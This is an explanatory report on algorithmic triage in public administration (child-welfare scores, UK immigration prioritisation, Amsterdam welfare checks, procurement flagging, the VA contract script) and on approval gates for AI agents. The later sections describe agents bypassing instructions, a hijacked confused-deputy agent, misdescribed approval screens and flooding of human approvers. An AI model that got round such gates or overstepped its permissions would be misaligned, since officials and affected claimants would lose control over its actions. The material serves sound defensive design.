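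The researchers suggest that the score freed workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could think about what had changed. The teams' notes mentioned the timing of events and the family's structure slightly more often when the score was available. Almost all the benefit came from complex reports, such as those whose notes recorded uncertainty.

If the tool had helped some families by taking visits from others, the comparison would have exaggerated its benefit, because part of the gap would be harm to the comparison group. Grimon and Mills tested this by checking whether children without a score did worse on days when more of the other families had one. They found no significant sign of this, but their estimates were imprecise, so the tool could still have taken some visits from other families.

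The evidence on fairness is weaker than the evidence on harm. Estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to a software error. With the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, whereas without it they investigated the Black children far more often. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

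The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires investigations in some cases that would get a low score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone across all realistic estimates of how much a visit helps, but the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm alone would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score. The case for keeping people in charge is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is much less direct than the evidence for giving them the score.

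Discussions took about as long with the tool as without it. About a quarter of them lasted at least 15 minutes, which is at least 75 minutes of staff time for a team of five. Few benefits offices could spend that long deciding the order of their claims. The tool never gave the teams a decision to accept, so they had to reach their own.

### Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches immigration records and recommends which action an official should consider next. The department described how it works in a dispute over an information request, which was decided by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), each of the tool's rules includes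 or excludes cases that meet certain conditions. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the tool lists the cases in order. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

Privacy International, a British campaign group, obtained some of the training material after a year of information requests. It reports that officials must explain their decision when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that this design pushes officials who have targets and backlogs towards accepting the tool's recommendations.

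Requiring reasons only for rejections clearly makes rejecting more work than accepting. It is sensible to ask for reasons, because they can show the department which rules are faulty. But the department could get the same information with less pressure on officials to accept if it also asked for a short reason in a random sample of acceptances. Giving officials less time to change an acceptance than a rejection may do more direct harm, since an official who accepts too quickly has less time to correct the mistake.

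Privacy International also says the material refers to recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers the residence rights of EU citizens. The tool processes data on people's health and vulnerabilities, and in some cases their location from electronic tags. The group warns that errors in the records could lead to wrong recommendations and notes that the Home Office has already listed thousands of people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status.

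The Home Office replies that IPIC only recommends which case an official should look at. It says the tool does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and that the department does not use it for decisions on bail conditions or removal directions. The department encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept. After staff accept a recommendation, an official still has to enter the action in the main casework system to carry it out. The department also checks its data and rules once a year using a random sample.

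The ICO accepted this description and let the department withhold the remaining details. But it was deciding whether the department could keep the information secret, and did not test how carefully officials review recommendations. The extra entry in the casework system is a real second step, but it adds little protection if the official who has just accepted the recommendation copies it across. The share of recommendations that officials accept and the time they spend on each would be much better evidence of how the review works.

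The department's argument for secrecy is also hard to reconcile with its claim that the tool only prioritises cases. It told the regulator that people who knew the criteria could make their cases extremely low priority and so effectively evade enforcement. If low priority can mean no enforcement, then high priority matters for the person who receives it, even though an official makes the final decision.

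In August 2025, Privacy International took its objections back to the regulator. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* challenges the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data through IPIC and a second tool, which the department uses to review electronic monitoring.

### Unequal errors in Amsterdam's welfare checks

A triage system can also make more mistakes about some groups than others. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply honestly for welfare, and a system wrongly flags 100 of the men and 150 of the women for investigation. Its false alarm rate is 10% for men and 15% for women, a difference that can't be seen in the overall rate of 12.5%. Even if officials clear all 250 people and nobody loses a payment unfairly, the women will have gone through 50 more investigations than the men, with the delays and questions these involve.

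Having an official approve each case does not solve this problem, because nothing in a single flagged file shows that the system flags honest women more often. To find the pattern, the office has to compare error rates across groups. It also has to investigate some applications that the system did not flag, to learn whether the system misses more fraud in one group than in another.

Amsterdam tested for unequal treatment in Smart Check, a system that selected welfare applications for investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city trained the system on historical data, and it used 15 data points about each application. An employee then checked the applications it selected. The register entry, written for the pilot, listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach and cited a bias analysis that covered characteristics such as age, country of birth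 and nationality.

The city abandoned the system after the pilot. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project, and the city gave them several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of their reporting, the city found bias in its first tests and revised the system, but some bias remained, including against women, when it tried the revised version on live applications. An account published by the Fund also says the pilot concluded that the system was still neither fair nor effective enough.

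Amsterdam was unusually careful. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contrasts it with Rotterdam, which said it had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and with the French social security agency CNAF, which confirmed it had never audited its model for bias. In both places, an official could have checked every flagged case without finding out whether the system treated people equally. Even in Amsterdam, the tests before the pilot were not enough, and only the pilot on live applications showed that the revised system was still biased.

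## Flagging risks in public procurement

Amsterdam's system picked out welfare applications for investigation. Public bodies also use software to check their own purchases. A body that wants to buy something usually publishes a tender, which invites firms to bid, and then signs a contract with the winner. Software can attach a *risk flag* to any tender, bid or contract that shows a pattern linked to fraud, collusion or error.

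Tender fraud can add 20% to the price of a contract, and sometimes 50%, according to evidence from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Dantas and Martins cite this evidence in *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, their study of a Brazilian flagging tool.

### What software computes a flag from

A flag is a reason to examine a purchase, but it doesn't establish wrongdoing, because each of the common indicators can have an innocent explanation.

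| Indicator | What the software does | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single bidder | Counts the valid bids | Only one firm in the region repairs that scanner |
| Very short deadline | Counts the days from publication to closing | A flood has destroyed a bridge |
| Linked owners | Matches bidders' owners, directors and addresses in company registers | Two sister firms prepared their bids separately |
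| Identical bid text | Compares the wording and file data of the bids | Both firms copied the buyer's template |
| Repeated contract changes | Adds up changes to price, scope and end date | Builders found asbestos |

A tender with several risk indicators is usually more suspicious than a tender with one, but the indicators are not always independent evidence. A five-day deadline makes a single bid more likely, so a tender flagged for both may have only one problem.

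Some signs of collusion appear only across many tenders. Cade, Brazil's competition authority, uses a tool called Cérebro to look for firms that take turns winning, submit bids meant to lose, or send in files with similar text and metadata. According to Dantas and Martins, a 2018 operation based on Cérebro's output identified suspicious behaviour by 13 firms, with evidence of collusion in 50 tenders and signs of coordination in more than 4,700.

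### Rules, classifiers and language models

A rule-based indicator tests a predefined condition, such as a bidding deadline of less than ten days. Anyone can confirm the result by hand, but it does not show why the deadline was short. The indicator also misses whatever its designers did not foresee. A dishonest buyer who knows the rules can set a deadline of eleven days, or evade a rule that flags single bids by arranging for a friendly firm to submit a second bid that has no chance of winning.

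A trained classifier learns from past tenders that people have labelled proper or improper, and gives each new tender a score. It can find combinations that nobody thought to write down. Its main weakness is the labels. Investigators discover only some fraud, and the rest is labelled proper in the training data, so the classifier learns to find the kinds of fraud that investigators already catch. A high score shows that a tender resembles past tenders labelled improper, not what happened in this one, so a supplier can hardly rebut it.

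A language model can read the text of the tender or contract. It might notice that a specification for office chairs fits only one manufacturer's product, or that two bids contain the same unusual argument in different words. It can also judge whether two descriptions refer to the same item, which makes it possible to compare the prices using ordinary statistics.

However, a language model can misread a figure or invent a reason. The same model writes the explanation for each flag, so an official still has to check it against the contract. The model may also lack facts that matter, such as whether the body's own staff could do the work. An office won't know how often the model is wrong about its contracts until it compares a sample of the model's answers with answers people have checked.

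### Why most flags can be wrong

Improper tenders are usually a small minority, which limits the usefulness of even a fairly accurate tool. Suppose 2% of 10,000 tenders are improper, and the tool catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

- True flags: 200 × 0.80 = 160
- False flags: 9,800 × 0.10 = 980
- Share of flags that are right: 160 ÷ (160 + 980) = about 14%

If each flag takes two hours to review, 1,140 flags take 2,280 hours, or 380 days for one reviewer working six hours a day. About six in seven flags concern a tender with nothing wrong with it.

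The tool raises so many false flags mainly because proper tenders outnumber improper ones by 49 to 1. If a vendor tested the same tool on equal numbers of each, 89% of the tool's flags would be right. An office should therefore ask how common improper tenders were in any test a vendor cites.

The office can raise the threshold score at which the tool flags a tender. This reduces false flags, but the tool then misses more improper tenders. The last two rows of this table show the trade-off using invented rates.

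| Threshold | Improper tenders caught | Improper tenders missed | Proper tenders flagged | Share of flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% | 2,280 hours |
| Higher | 120 | 80 | 294 | 29% | 828 hours |
| Highest | 80 | 120 | 98 | 45% | 356 hours |

The original threshold may be worth the extra work, although it looks wasteful beside the other two. Compared with the higher threshold, it takes 1,452 more hours and catches 40 more improper tenders, or about 36 hours for each. If fraud adds 20% to a contract that should cost €200,000, the loss is €40,000, far more than the cost of 36 hours of an official's time. This assumes that the office has enough staff time and that reviewers recognise improper tenders.

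It also assumes that a flag does not harm the supplier. The original threshold flags 686 more proper tenders than the higher one. If each flag delayed a tender by a month, the calculation would leave out the harm to firms and buyers. A low threshold is therefore reasonable only if a flag leads only to a look at the file.

### ALICE in Brazil

ALICE is a tool that the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), the Brazilian federal government's internal audit and anti-corruption office, developed in 2014. It relies largely on rules. Borges, Belga and colleagues, in *ALICE*, an account by its own team, describe 37 automated tests that it applies to about 500 purchases a day:

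- Text searches look for wording in tender documents that could restrict competition.
- Database checks compare suppliers with official records, including lists of firms barred from public contracts. The tool draws on 46 databases in total.
- A price test compares an item with past government purchases, allowing for quantity and location.

ALICE then emails reports to more than 900 users in 312 public bodies, and opens a task in the CGU's audit system for the most critical alerts. Auditors confirm or dismiss the signs it reports. ALICE does not yet detect collusion between bidders, but the team plans to add this.

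Dantas and Martins, who are CGU auditors, reviewed all 17 alerts from 2021 about three state-owned technology and telecoms companies and classified 13 of them (76.4%) as false alarms. The false alarms included alerts about tenders for lift maintenance in São Paulo and for LED tubes in Rio de Janeiro. One of the correct alerts concerned a purchase of laptops.

The two auditors chose these companies because their data were easy to get and the auditors had little time, so the result may not hold for other buyers. Even if the 17 alerts had been a random sample, the true share of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. The study also did not measure how many improper tenders ALICE missed. Dantas and Martins nevertheless judged the tool efficient because its financial benefits exceeded its costs, mainly the auditors' time. That is quite possible, since cancelling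 one purchase can save enough money to cover many reviews of false alarms.

Borges and colleagues report that the CGU has since switched off the weakest tests, and that users trust the system more because it produces fewer false positives. They give no false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how much it has improved. They also say that an audit prompted by an alert can take eight days, while a conventional audit takes 400 on average. But auditing one tender is probably a much smaller job than a conventional audit, so the difference is not all due to ALICE.

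In 2019 the CGU intervened in 41 tenders after alerts, and public bodies then revoked 9, suspended 15 and adjusted 11. In 2020 ALICE sent 1,276 alerts, which led to 77 preventive audits, or 6% of alerts. That percentage isn't an accuracy rate, because auditors open an audit only if they think the risk justifies one.

The CGU reports that tenders worth more than R$11.7 billion received alerts between 2019 and 2023, but this figure doesn't measure how much fraud they contained. Nova Lei Licitação, a Brazilian procurement website, reports savings of R$257 million from 206 preventive audits since 2024. Those audits covered purchases worth R$25.6 billion, so the savings were about 1% of the value examined. In a master's thesis, Menezes (2022) estimated that Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, had used ALICE to prevent about R$291 million of potentially improper spending between 2017 and 2020.

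### Arachne and Prozorro

The European Commission offers a tool called Arachne to the national authorities that manage EU funds. They upload data on projects, contracts and recipients. Arachne compares the data with outside databases on matters such as company ownership, then scores the projects, contracts and recipients on a large set of risk indicators. The Commission treats a high score as grounds for a check, not as proof of an irregularity.

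A low score does not prove that a contract is clean, because the data may be incomplete. For example, if an authority leaves subcontractors out of its data, Arachne cannot detect that the winner has subcontracted the work to a firm that bid against it.

Prozorro, Ukraine's electronic procurement system, publishes detailed data on tenders, bids and contracts. The State Audit Service uses automatic risk indicators to help it choose which purchases to monitor, and its auditors then decide whether the buyer broke the rules. Journalists and campaigners can use the same data to calculate their own indicators and check whether the official ones miss purchases they consider suspicious.

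To measure how accurate these systems are, an office needs to know what share of flags reviewers confirm. It also needs to check a random sample of unflagged tenders to estimate how many improper ones the system misses. The number of indicators or flags would not show accuracy.

### The Veterans Affairs contract script

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care and benefits to veterans, used a script with a language model to flag contracts for possible cancellation. The script looked for contracts the department could do without and was not designed to find fraud. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all said the script was flawed.

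A presidential order in February had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, started work at the VA on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then ran. He wrote the first version of the script the next day, with help from AI.

The script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words by ProPublica's estimate. The model extracted details such as the contract's number and total value from this text. It then processed the same text again to classify whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it.

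His instructions to the model were to exclude "direct patient care" and flag work that VA staff could easily do. ProPublica reviewed the instructions with experts and found that they left important terms undefined and gave the model little information about how the department works. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It flagged over 500 of them on the grounds that staff could take over the work, although the department had a hiring freeze at the time.

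ProPublica reported several kinds of error:

- The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, which would make them worth some $37 billion together. Some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases already held the correct values.
- It flagged contracts for internet service, reasoning that a connection was several steps removed from patient care and that staff could probably provide it.
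- It flagged one contract after failing to find any of the details it was looking for. The contract was for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely.
- It flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services", in one case while describing the work as essential.

The ceiling-lift error is the most instructive, because a better model might still have made it. The model saw no evidence that the contract supported patients and took that as a reason to mark it for cancellation. A script that followed the fail-closed principle would have returned "not enough information" and left the contract alone until someone had read it.

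ProPublica also found that the only instructions added in response to the model's past errors were for cases where it had flagged too few contracts. Each such change lowers the threshold for flagging a contract, and nobody appears to have counted the resulting false flags.

#### What staff reviewed

Lavingia said he gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, that others decided what to cancel, and that nobody terminated a contract without human review. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He also said VA staff later corrected the contract values.

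The department defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent". In a fuller reply, which ProPublica reported in June 2025, its press secretary said decisions rested on careful reviews at several levels by senior leaders, contracting officials and the career experts responsible for each contract. He said the terminations would not harm veterans' care or benefits. He had said earlier that the VA would have a contingency plan before cancelling any services to veterans or work it could not do itself.

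Many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who had made the final decision on a contract. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had little time to defend a contract. One employee recalled having just a few hours, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Those limits applied to earlier reviews, so they don't show how staff handled his list. In their public statements, Lavingia and the department did not make clear whether reviewers read each contract in full or relied on the model's account of it.

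#### What the inspector general found

The VA's cancellations cannot all be attributed to the script. In a letter asking the department's inspector general to investigate, two members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025) describe a first wave of cancellations in late February, weeks before Lavingia started. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts that were on his list, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research, but this overlap does not prove that the flags caused the cancellations.

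The inspector general's findings appeared in September 2026. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the office examined 2,210 contract actions. The VA had terminated 435 of them, terminated and then reinstated another 100, and never terminated the other 1,675, so it reversed about 19% of its terminations. One of the reinstated contracts paid for audits of invoices from firms that carry out disability examinations, and the VA reinstated it after about six months.

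The worst time pressure also came before the script. On 21 February 2025 officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions and get the necessary approvals. Some offices did not finish, and four days later senior advisers and DOGE representatives told officials to terminate the contracts anyway. The number of proposed terminations fell as the reviews went on, which suggests that staff caught mistakes when they had time to do the reviews.

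The inspector general nevertheless found that contracting officials had generally complied with federal purchasing rules. Evidently, a termination can follow the rules and the department may still reverse it later. The senators had asked for a review of how the department used AI, but Military Times reports no finding on the script's role.

Accounts of what the VA cut also differ. The senators' staff counted more than 650 terminated contracts by the end of May 2025 and thought most were for direct services to veterans or critical operations. The inspector general classified 86% of the 435 terminated actions as consulting. The two counts cover different sets of contracts, and a consulting contract can support a critical operation, such as preparing a hospital for accreditation.

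The VA responded that the report confirmed it had cut wasteful and duplicative contracts, saved more than $1 billion and done no harm to care or benefits. But the inspector general had valued the 435 actions at $1.1 billion in total and said this was not a measure of savings, because it included money already spent and left out the cost of ending the contracts. By then the VA had agreed to pay about $10.6 million in 117 settlements and had reached another 150 at no cost.

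### From a flag to a consequence

A flag affects a supplier only when someone acts on it. That action can range from asking the supplier a question to ending its contract, and the more harm it can do, the stronger the case for letting the supplier respond first. The table shows how this arrangement's approval rule applies, but the supplier's right to respond depends on the country and the contract.

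| Consequence | Approval by a contracting official | When the supplier can usually respond |
|---|---|---|
| Internal query | Not needed | Not applicable |
| Request to a supplier for information | Needed if the request is binding or a failure to answer has consequences | In its answer |
| Pause in a tender | Needed | Often only afterwards |
| Exclusion of a bidder | Needed | Before the decision, in most cases |
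| Termination for a supplier's failure | Needed | Usually before the decision |
| Termination for the buyer's convenience | Needed | Afterwards, mainly about payment |

A request for information is often the best response to a flag. The TCU's *Tecnologia da Informação* reports that auditors sent 42 electronic messages while using ALICE to monitor 95 technology tenders in 2022 and 2023. Asking the buyer about a short deadline takes little effort, and the answer may resolve the concern. Questioning bidders suspected of collusion is riskier because it alerts them, and they may then destroy evidence. Such a question should therefore require an official's approval, even if it binds nobody.

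A pause does not permanently change anyone's legal rights, but it can delay a service or outlast a bid's validity period, so an agent should not be able to impose one just because a score has crossed a threshold.

Exclusion takes away a firm's chance of a contract, so the law often lets the firm respond first. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a buyer must ask a bidder to explain a price that looks abnormally low before rejecting the bid for that reason. A firm that meets a ground for exclusion, such as past misconduct, can generally offer evidence that it has corrected the problem.

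The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to linked owners in *Assitur* (2009). Italian law barred firms under common control from competing in the same tender. The court held that a buyer could not exclude such firms without first letting them show that the link had not influenced their bids. A system that rejected every pair of bids flagged for linked owners would deny firms that chance.

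In the United States, a federal agency that wants to bar a firm from future contracts normally has to notify the firm and let it respond first. But the agency can suspend the firm immediately, on adequate evidence, and hear its objections afterwards.

If a US agency wants to end a contract because the supplier has failed to perform, it usually has to give the supplier notice, and often time to correct the failure. It can also terminate for convenience, which requires no fault and generally no prior hearing, but the supplier can then claim its costs. In either case the decision belongs to a contracting officer, so an AI agent must not have permissions that let it issue the notice itself.

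According to the senators' letter, the VA contracts their staff counted were terminated for convenience. The suppliers could therefore negotiate over money, but they had no general right to correct a mistaken flag before the contract ended. A department can still send the supplier the reason for the flag and allow a few days for a reply. The firm that maintained the ceiling lifts could have quoted its contract, which describes the lifts as critical safety devices.

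## How the approval gate works

Requiring an official to approve a contract termination or a payment suspension protects people only if the software cannot carry out the step without her approval. The approval gate must ensure this for every proposal, including one nobody has opened and one approved three weeks ago. It does this by giving each proposal a state and allowing only certain changes from one state to another.

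### The states of a proposal

| State | What has happened | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The agent is preparing the proposal | On hold, withdrawn |
| On hold | The gate has stored the exact content, which waits for a reviewer | Approved, rejected, expired, withdrawn |
| Approved | An authorised reviewer has approved the stored content | Rechecked, on hold, expired, withdrawn |
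| Rechecked | The software has just confirmed that the approval is still good | Carried out |
| Carried out | The step has taken effect | None |
| Rejected | A reviewer has refused the proposal | None |
| Expired | The time limit has passed | None |
| Withdrawn | An official has cancelled the proposal, or the agent has dropped its own draft | None |

The gate treats "approved" and "carried out" as separate states because time can pass between them and computers can fail. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) points out that an approval can be authentic but stale, and that a timeout can leave the outcome unknown. If the payment system does not respond, the software should check whether the payment is suspended rather than assume that the suspension failed and send it again.

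The content cannot change once the proposal is on hold. If the agent finds a better date for the suspension, it has to submit a new proposal. If the reviewer rewords the letter, the gate stores her version, and she approves that version.

Withdrawing a proposal can harm someone, just as blocking a step can. If an agent withdraws a proposal to start a payment, the claimant goes without the money even though no official has made a decision. Only an official should therefore be able to withdraw a proposal that is already on hold.

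### Keeping the credentials away from the agent

The agent must not have the credentials (passwords or digital keys) that the payment system requires to suspend payments, so that it remains blocked even if it doesn't follow its instructions. Telling the agent not to suspend payments is the simplest way to stop it, but it may misread the instruction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives.

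In the benefits office, the agent's account can search records, save drafts and submit proposals to the gate. A separate program, the *executor*, has the credentials for the payment system and takes work only from the gate. The executor contains no AI model, so nothing written in a case file can influence what it does. If the agent sends a suspension straight to the payment system, the system rejects it.

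An executor with permanent credentials is an attractive target because anyone who breaks into it can suspend every payment. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a design for controlling what agents do, in which the system issues a credential only after it has permitted an action, and the credential works only for that action. Someone who stole the credential could only take an action the gate had already permitted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend these just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions.

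The agent must also be unable to approve its own proposals. If the office runs the agent under an official's login, which is a convenient way to give it access to her files, the agent also gets her power to approve.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that the agent cannot reach. The gateway stores the exact action, builds the approval screen from it, and later carries out only what it stored. The reviewer therefore sees the action itself rather than the agent's description of it. Otherwise, an agent could describe the suspension of one claimant while the actual instruction named another.

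The design was tested in 27,108 scripted trials and on 609 attacks from AgentDojo, a public test set for agents. It stopped attempts to swap in a different action, reuse an old approval or stretch an approval beyond what it covered. All three succeeded every time when the approval was not tied to a specific action. Asking for confirmation on a second device, such as a phone, had no measurable benefit over using a trusted screen on the same computer. But flooding a simulated human approver with requests still worked 45% to 60% of the time, so even a technically sound gate can depend on how much the reviewer has to read.

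### The execution rule

The executor applies one rule immediately before each step:

```
carry out the step only if ALL of these are true:
    an approval exists, and nobody has used or withdrawn it
    the approver has authority for this kind of step now
    hash(content about to run) = hash(content approved)
    the case file has not materially changed since approval
    neither the proposal nor the approval has expired

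if any is false, or any check gives no answer:
    do not carry out the step
```

The last two lines make the rule fail-closed. If the staff directory is down and the software cannot confirm the approver's authority, the step does not happen.

The gate checks the approver's authority when the step runs, so an approval lapses if she has lost her delegation by then. This will sometimes block a step that she was entitled to approve at the time, and a colleague will have to review it again. But it also stops approvals from an account that the office has closed because someone stole the password. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn about systems that check permissions only at startup, since an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer valid.

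The third condition uses a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a modern method. The gate calculates the hash when the reviewer approves the proposal, and the executor calculates it again from the content it is about to run. If someone has changed "1 May" to "1 April" after the approval, the two hashes will not match.

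*ZeroGate* (2026) describes the same repeat calculation and contrasts it with relying on a stored "approved" flag, which would stay the same even if the content changed after approval.

A stray space or a change in the order of two fields in a form changes the hash, even when the action is the same. Faramesh therefore converts every action to a standard format before it calculates the hash. It also treats some different words as equivalent. In one of Fatmi's examples, "deploy" and "release" become the same operation. Merging words this way is risky in a benefits office, where "suspend" and "terminate" may look like synonyms but have different legal effects, so an office should standardise the formatting but not the wording.

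Faramesh also discards the agent's written justification before it calculates the hash. In case handling, the official approves the reasons along with the decision, and the claimant may appeal against both, so the hash should cover the letter and the stated reasons as well as the suspension.

Each approval should also work only once. Otherwise, if the software recovers a €300 overpayment, gets no reply and tries again, it may take €600. In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) give each change an identifying key, and a repeated request with the same key returns the first result without running again. By default their system keeps keys for 24 hours, so a request that got no reply on Friday afternoon could run a second time if it is retried on Monday morning. A public body would need to keep the keys for much longer.

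### When medical evidence arrives after approval

In a variation on the earlier example, the sister of the man whose medical review form is overdue never telephones. On 9 April the reviewer finds nothing in his file to explain the delay. She approves the letter and the suspension from 1 May, and the gate records that she saw version 14 of the file. The executor checks the letter against the rule, finds every condition met and sends it the same day.

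On 24 April a hospital writes that the man was an inpatient from 8 March to 20 April. A clerk adds the letter to his file, which becomes version 15. On 30 April, just before the office prepares the May payments, the executor applies the rule to the suspension. The approval exists, the reviewer still has her authority, the hashes match and nothing has expired. But the file has changed, so the proposal goes back on hold and the man receives his €800. The reviewer reads the hospital's letter, rejects the suspension and approves a new letter telling him his payment will continue.

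This works only because the executor waited. If it had entered the suspension in the payment system on 9 April, to take effect on 1 May, the step would already have been complete when the hospital wrote. The recheck should therefore come at the last moment the office can still stop the step.

Even then, the hospital's letter could enter the file in the second between the check and the suspension. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* calls for an atomic recheck, in which the software treats several checks as a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Software can lock a case file for that long, but the payment system is usually separate, so in practice a very small gap remains.

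Deciding which changes are material is harder. Treating every change as material is safest, but it takes time. Suppose 60 of the office's approvals each day are for steps on a later date, and a third of those files gain a new document before the step runs. That adds 20 reviews a day, which at 12 minutes each take four of the six hours the reviewers have to spare.

The office could reduce the work by listing changes that don't matter, such as a corrected telephone number. The list has to include the gate's own entries, because otherwise recording an approval in the file would cancel the approval. Any change not listed should count as material, and the office, not the agent, should decide what goes on the list.

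No version of the rule can detect evidence that has not reached the file. If the hospital's letter is in an unopened envelope or another man's file on 30 April, all five conditions hold and the suspension goes ahead.

### Three published designs

Fatmi's Faramesh, Pan and Hou's tool interfaces, and the design in Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) all include a human approval step. They differ in what happens between the approval and the action, so the hospital's letter is a good test of them.

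Faramesh, Fatmi's design, permits, defers or denies each action. It defers an action that needs a person's approval. When the person approves, the system adds the approval to its record of the current situation and evaluates the action again, and it may still deny the action. If it permits the action, the permit has a time limit and includes a digest of the recorded situation. The office has to decide what the second evaluation covers. It would catch the hospital's letter if the office had included the contents of the case file in the record and written a rule about changes to them.

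Tallam's architecture has one part that decides whether an action may go ahead and four that enforce the decision through the network, user identities, devices and data. The architecture can escalate an action, which pauses the agent and sends the decision to a higher authority. That authority's decision then applies to the action as it stood when the agent paused. Tallam's definition of escalation does not require the facts to be checked again, although other checkpoints in the architecture could do this.

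A public body would need to change two features of the design. The higher authority can be another AI agent, which the propose-only arrangement rules out. The system can also rewrite an action before it runs, for example to hide a sensitive identifier. If it did so after the approval, the action that ran would differ from the one the official approved.

Pan and Hou's system saves a complete snapshot of the proposed action, including the records it refers to. After approval, it loads the snapshot and resumes from where it stopped. This guarantees that the system runs the action the official approved. But as Pan and Hou describe it, nothing checks whether the facts have changed between the approval and the action, so the man's payment would stop. Some of their tools then compare the result with the intended one, and that check would pass because the payment was meant to be suspended.

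Their method of deciding what needs approval also suits a business better than a benefits office. It scores each action for risk, lowers the score by one level if the action affects a single record, and sends actions that score "high" or above for approval. A high-risk action against one person could therefore fall to "medium" and run without approval. Most decisions in case handling affect only one person, but that does not make them less serious.

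| Design | What the authors tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Faramesh | A prototype on one developer's computer | No action ran twice in 1,000,000 duplicate requests, and a typical decision took about 2 milliseconds |
| Five-plane architecture | The core that evaluates policy, without a live agent | The limits on delegated powers held in every trial, and a decision took less than 10 microseconds |
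| Agent-First Tool APIs | 50 tasks, and four weeks in a commercial system for managing work orders | The agent completed 44 tasks, against 32 with conventional interfaces, and 23 of 1,247 changes triggered an unnecessary escalation |

None of these tests took place in a public body or measured whether human approvers made good decisions. The results show that a gate can be fast and can apply its rules consistently, but they give little evidence of how many harmful steps it would stop in an office. Pan and Hou count unnecessary escalations but give no count of risky changes that went through without escalation.

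Fatmi's coverage figure is also puzzling. Tens of thousands of attempts to bypass the gate all failed, yet the prototype's measured coverage was 99.93%. By the paper's definition, this means that about 7 in 10,000 attempted actions ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced deliberately, but a fail-closed gate ought to refuse actions under those conditions.

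With conventional interfaces, the agent used an invented or wrong identifier in 14 of the 50 tasks, and even with the new ones it did so in two. A reviewer who sees only a claim number may not notice that it belongs to somebody else, so the approval screen should also show the name, date of birth and payment linked to that number.

### Steps that a gate can miss

An approval gate can stop only the actions that are routed through it. In the Canadian example, an agent's drafted replies closed service requests, which bypassed the gate. The Government of Canada also describes a well-prepared version of the same office, where the agent works in a draft-only mode, cannot send final replies or change a request's status, and has a short list of permitted actions. If the agent triggers a closure, it pauses automatically and alerts the team. Staff have a stop button and a tested way to reopen requests.

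Even in this version, the agent triggers closures when demand surges, and staff have to reopen the cases. This is probably because the ticketing system, not the agent, changes the status. The safeguards limit the damage but do not prevent the closures. Faramesh would probably not prevent them either, since Fatmi's guarantees exclude side effects inside the tools an agent uses. Before connecting a tool, an office can run each permitted action in a test copy of its systems and list everything that changes, including changes nobody asked for.

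The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an invented procurement agent with a different weakness. To avoid friction, its owners give it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and review these permissions only once, when they deploy it. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. Security specialists call such an agent a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

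The agent should have been able to draft a change to a contract but not to record one. Adding an approval screen would not have protected this organisation, because the attacker could have used the agent's credentials to bypass the screen. The office can test whether the agent is able to record changes by logging in with its account and trying to record one to a dummy contract.

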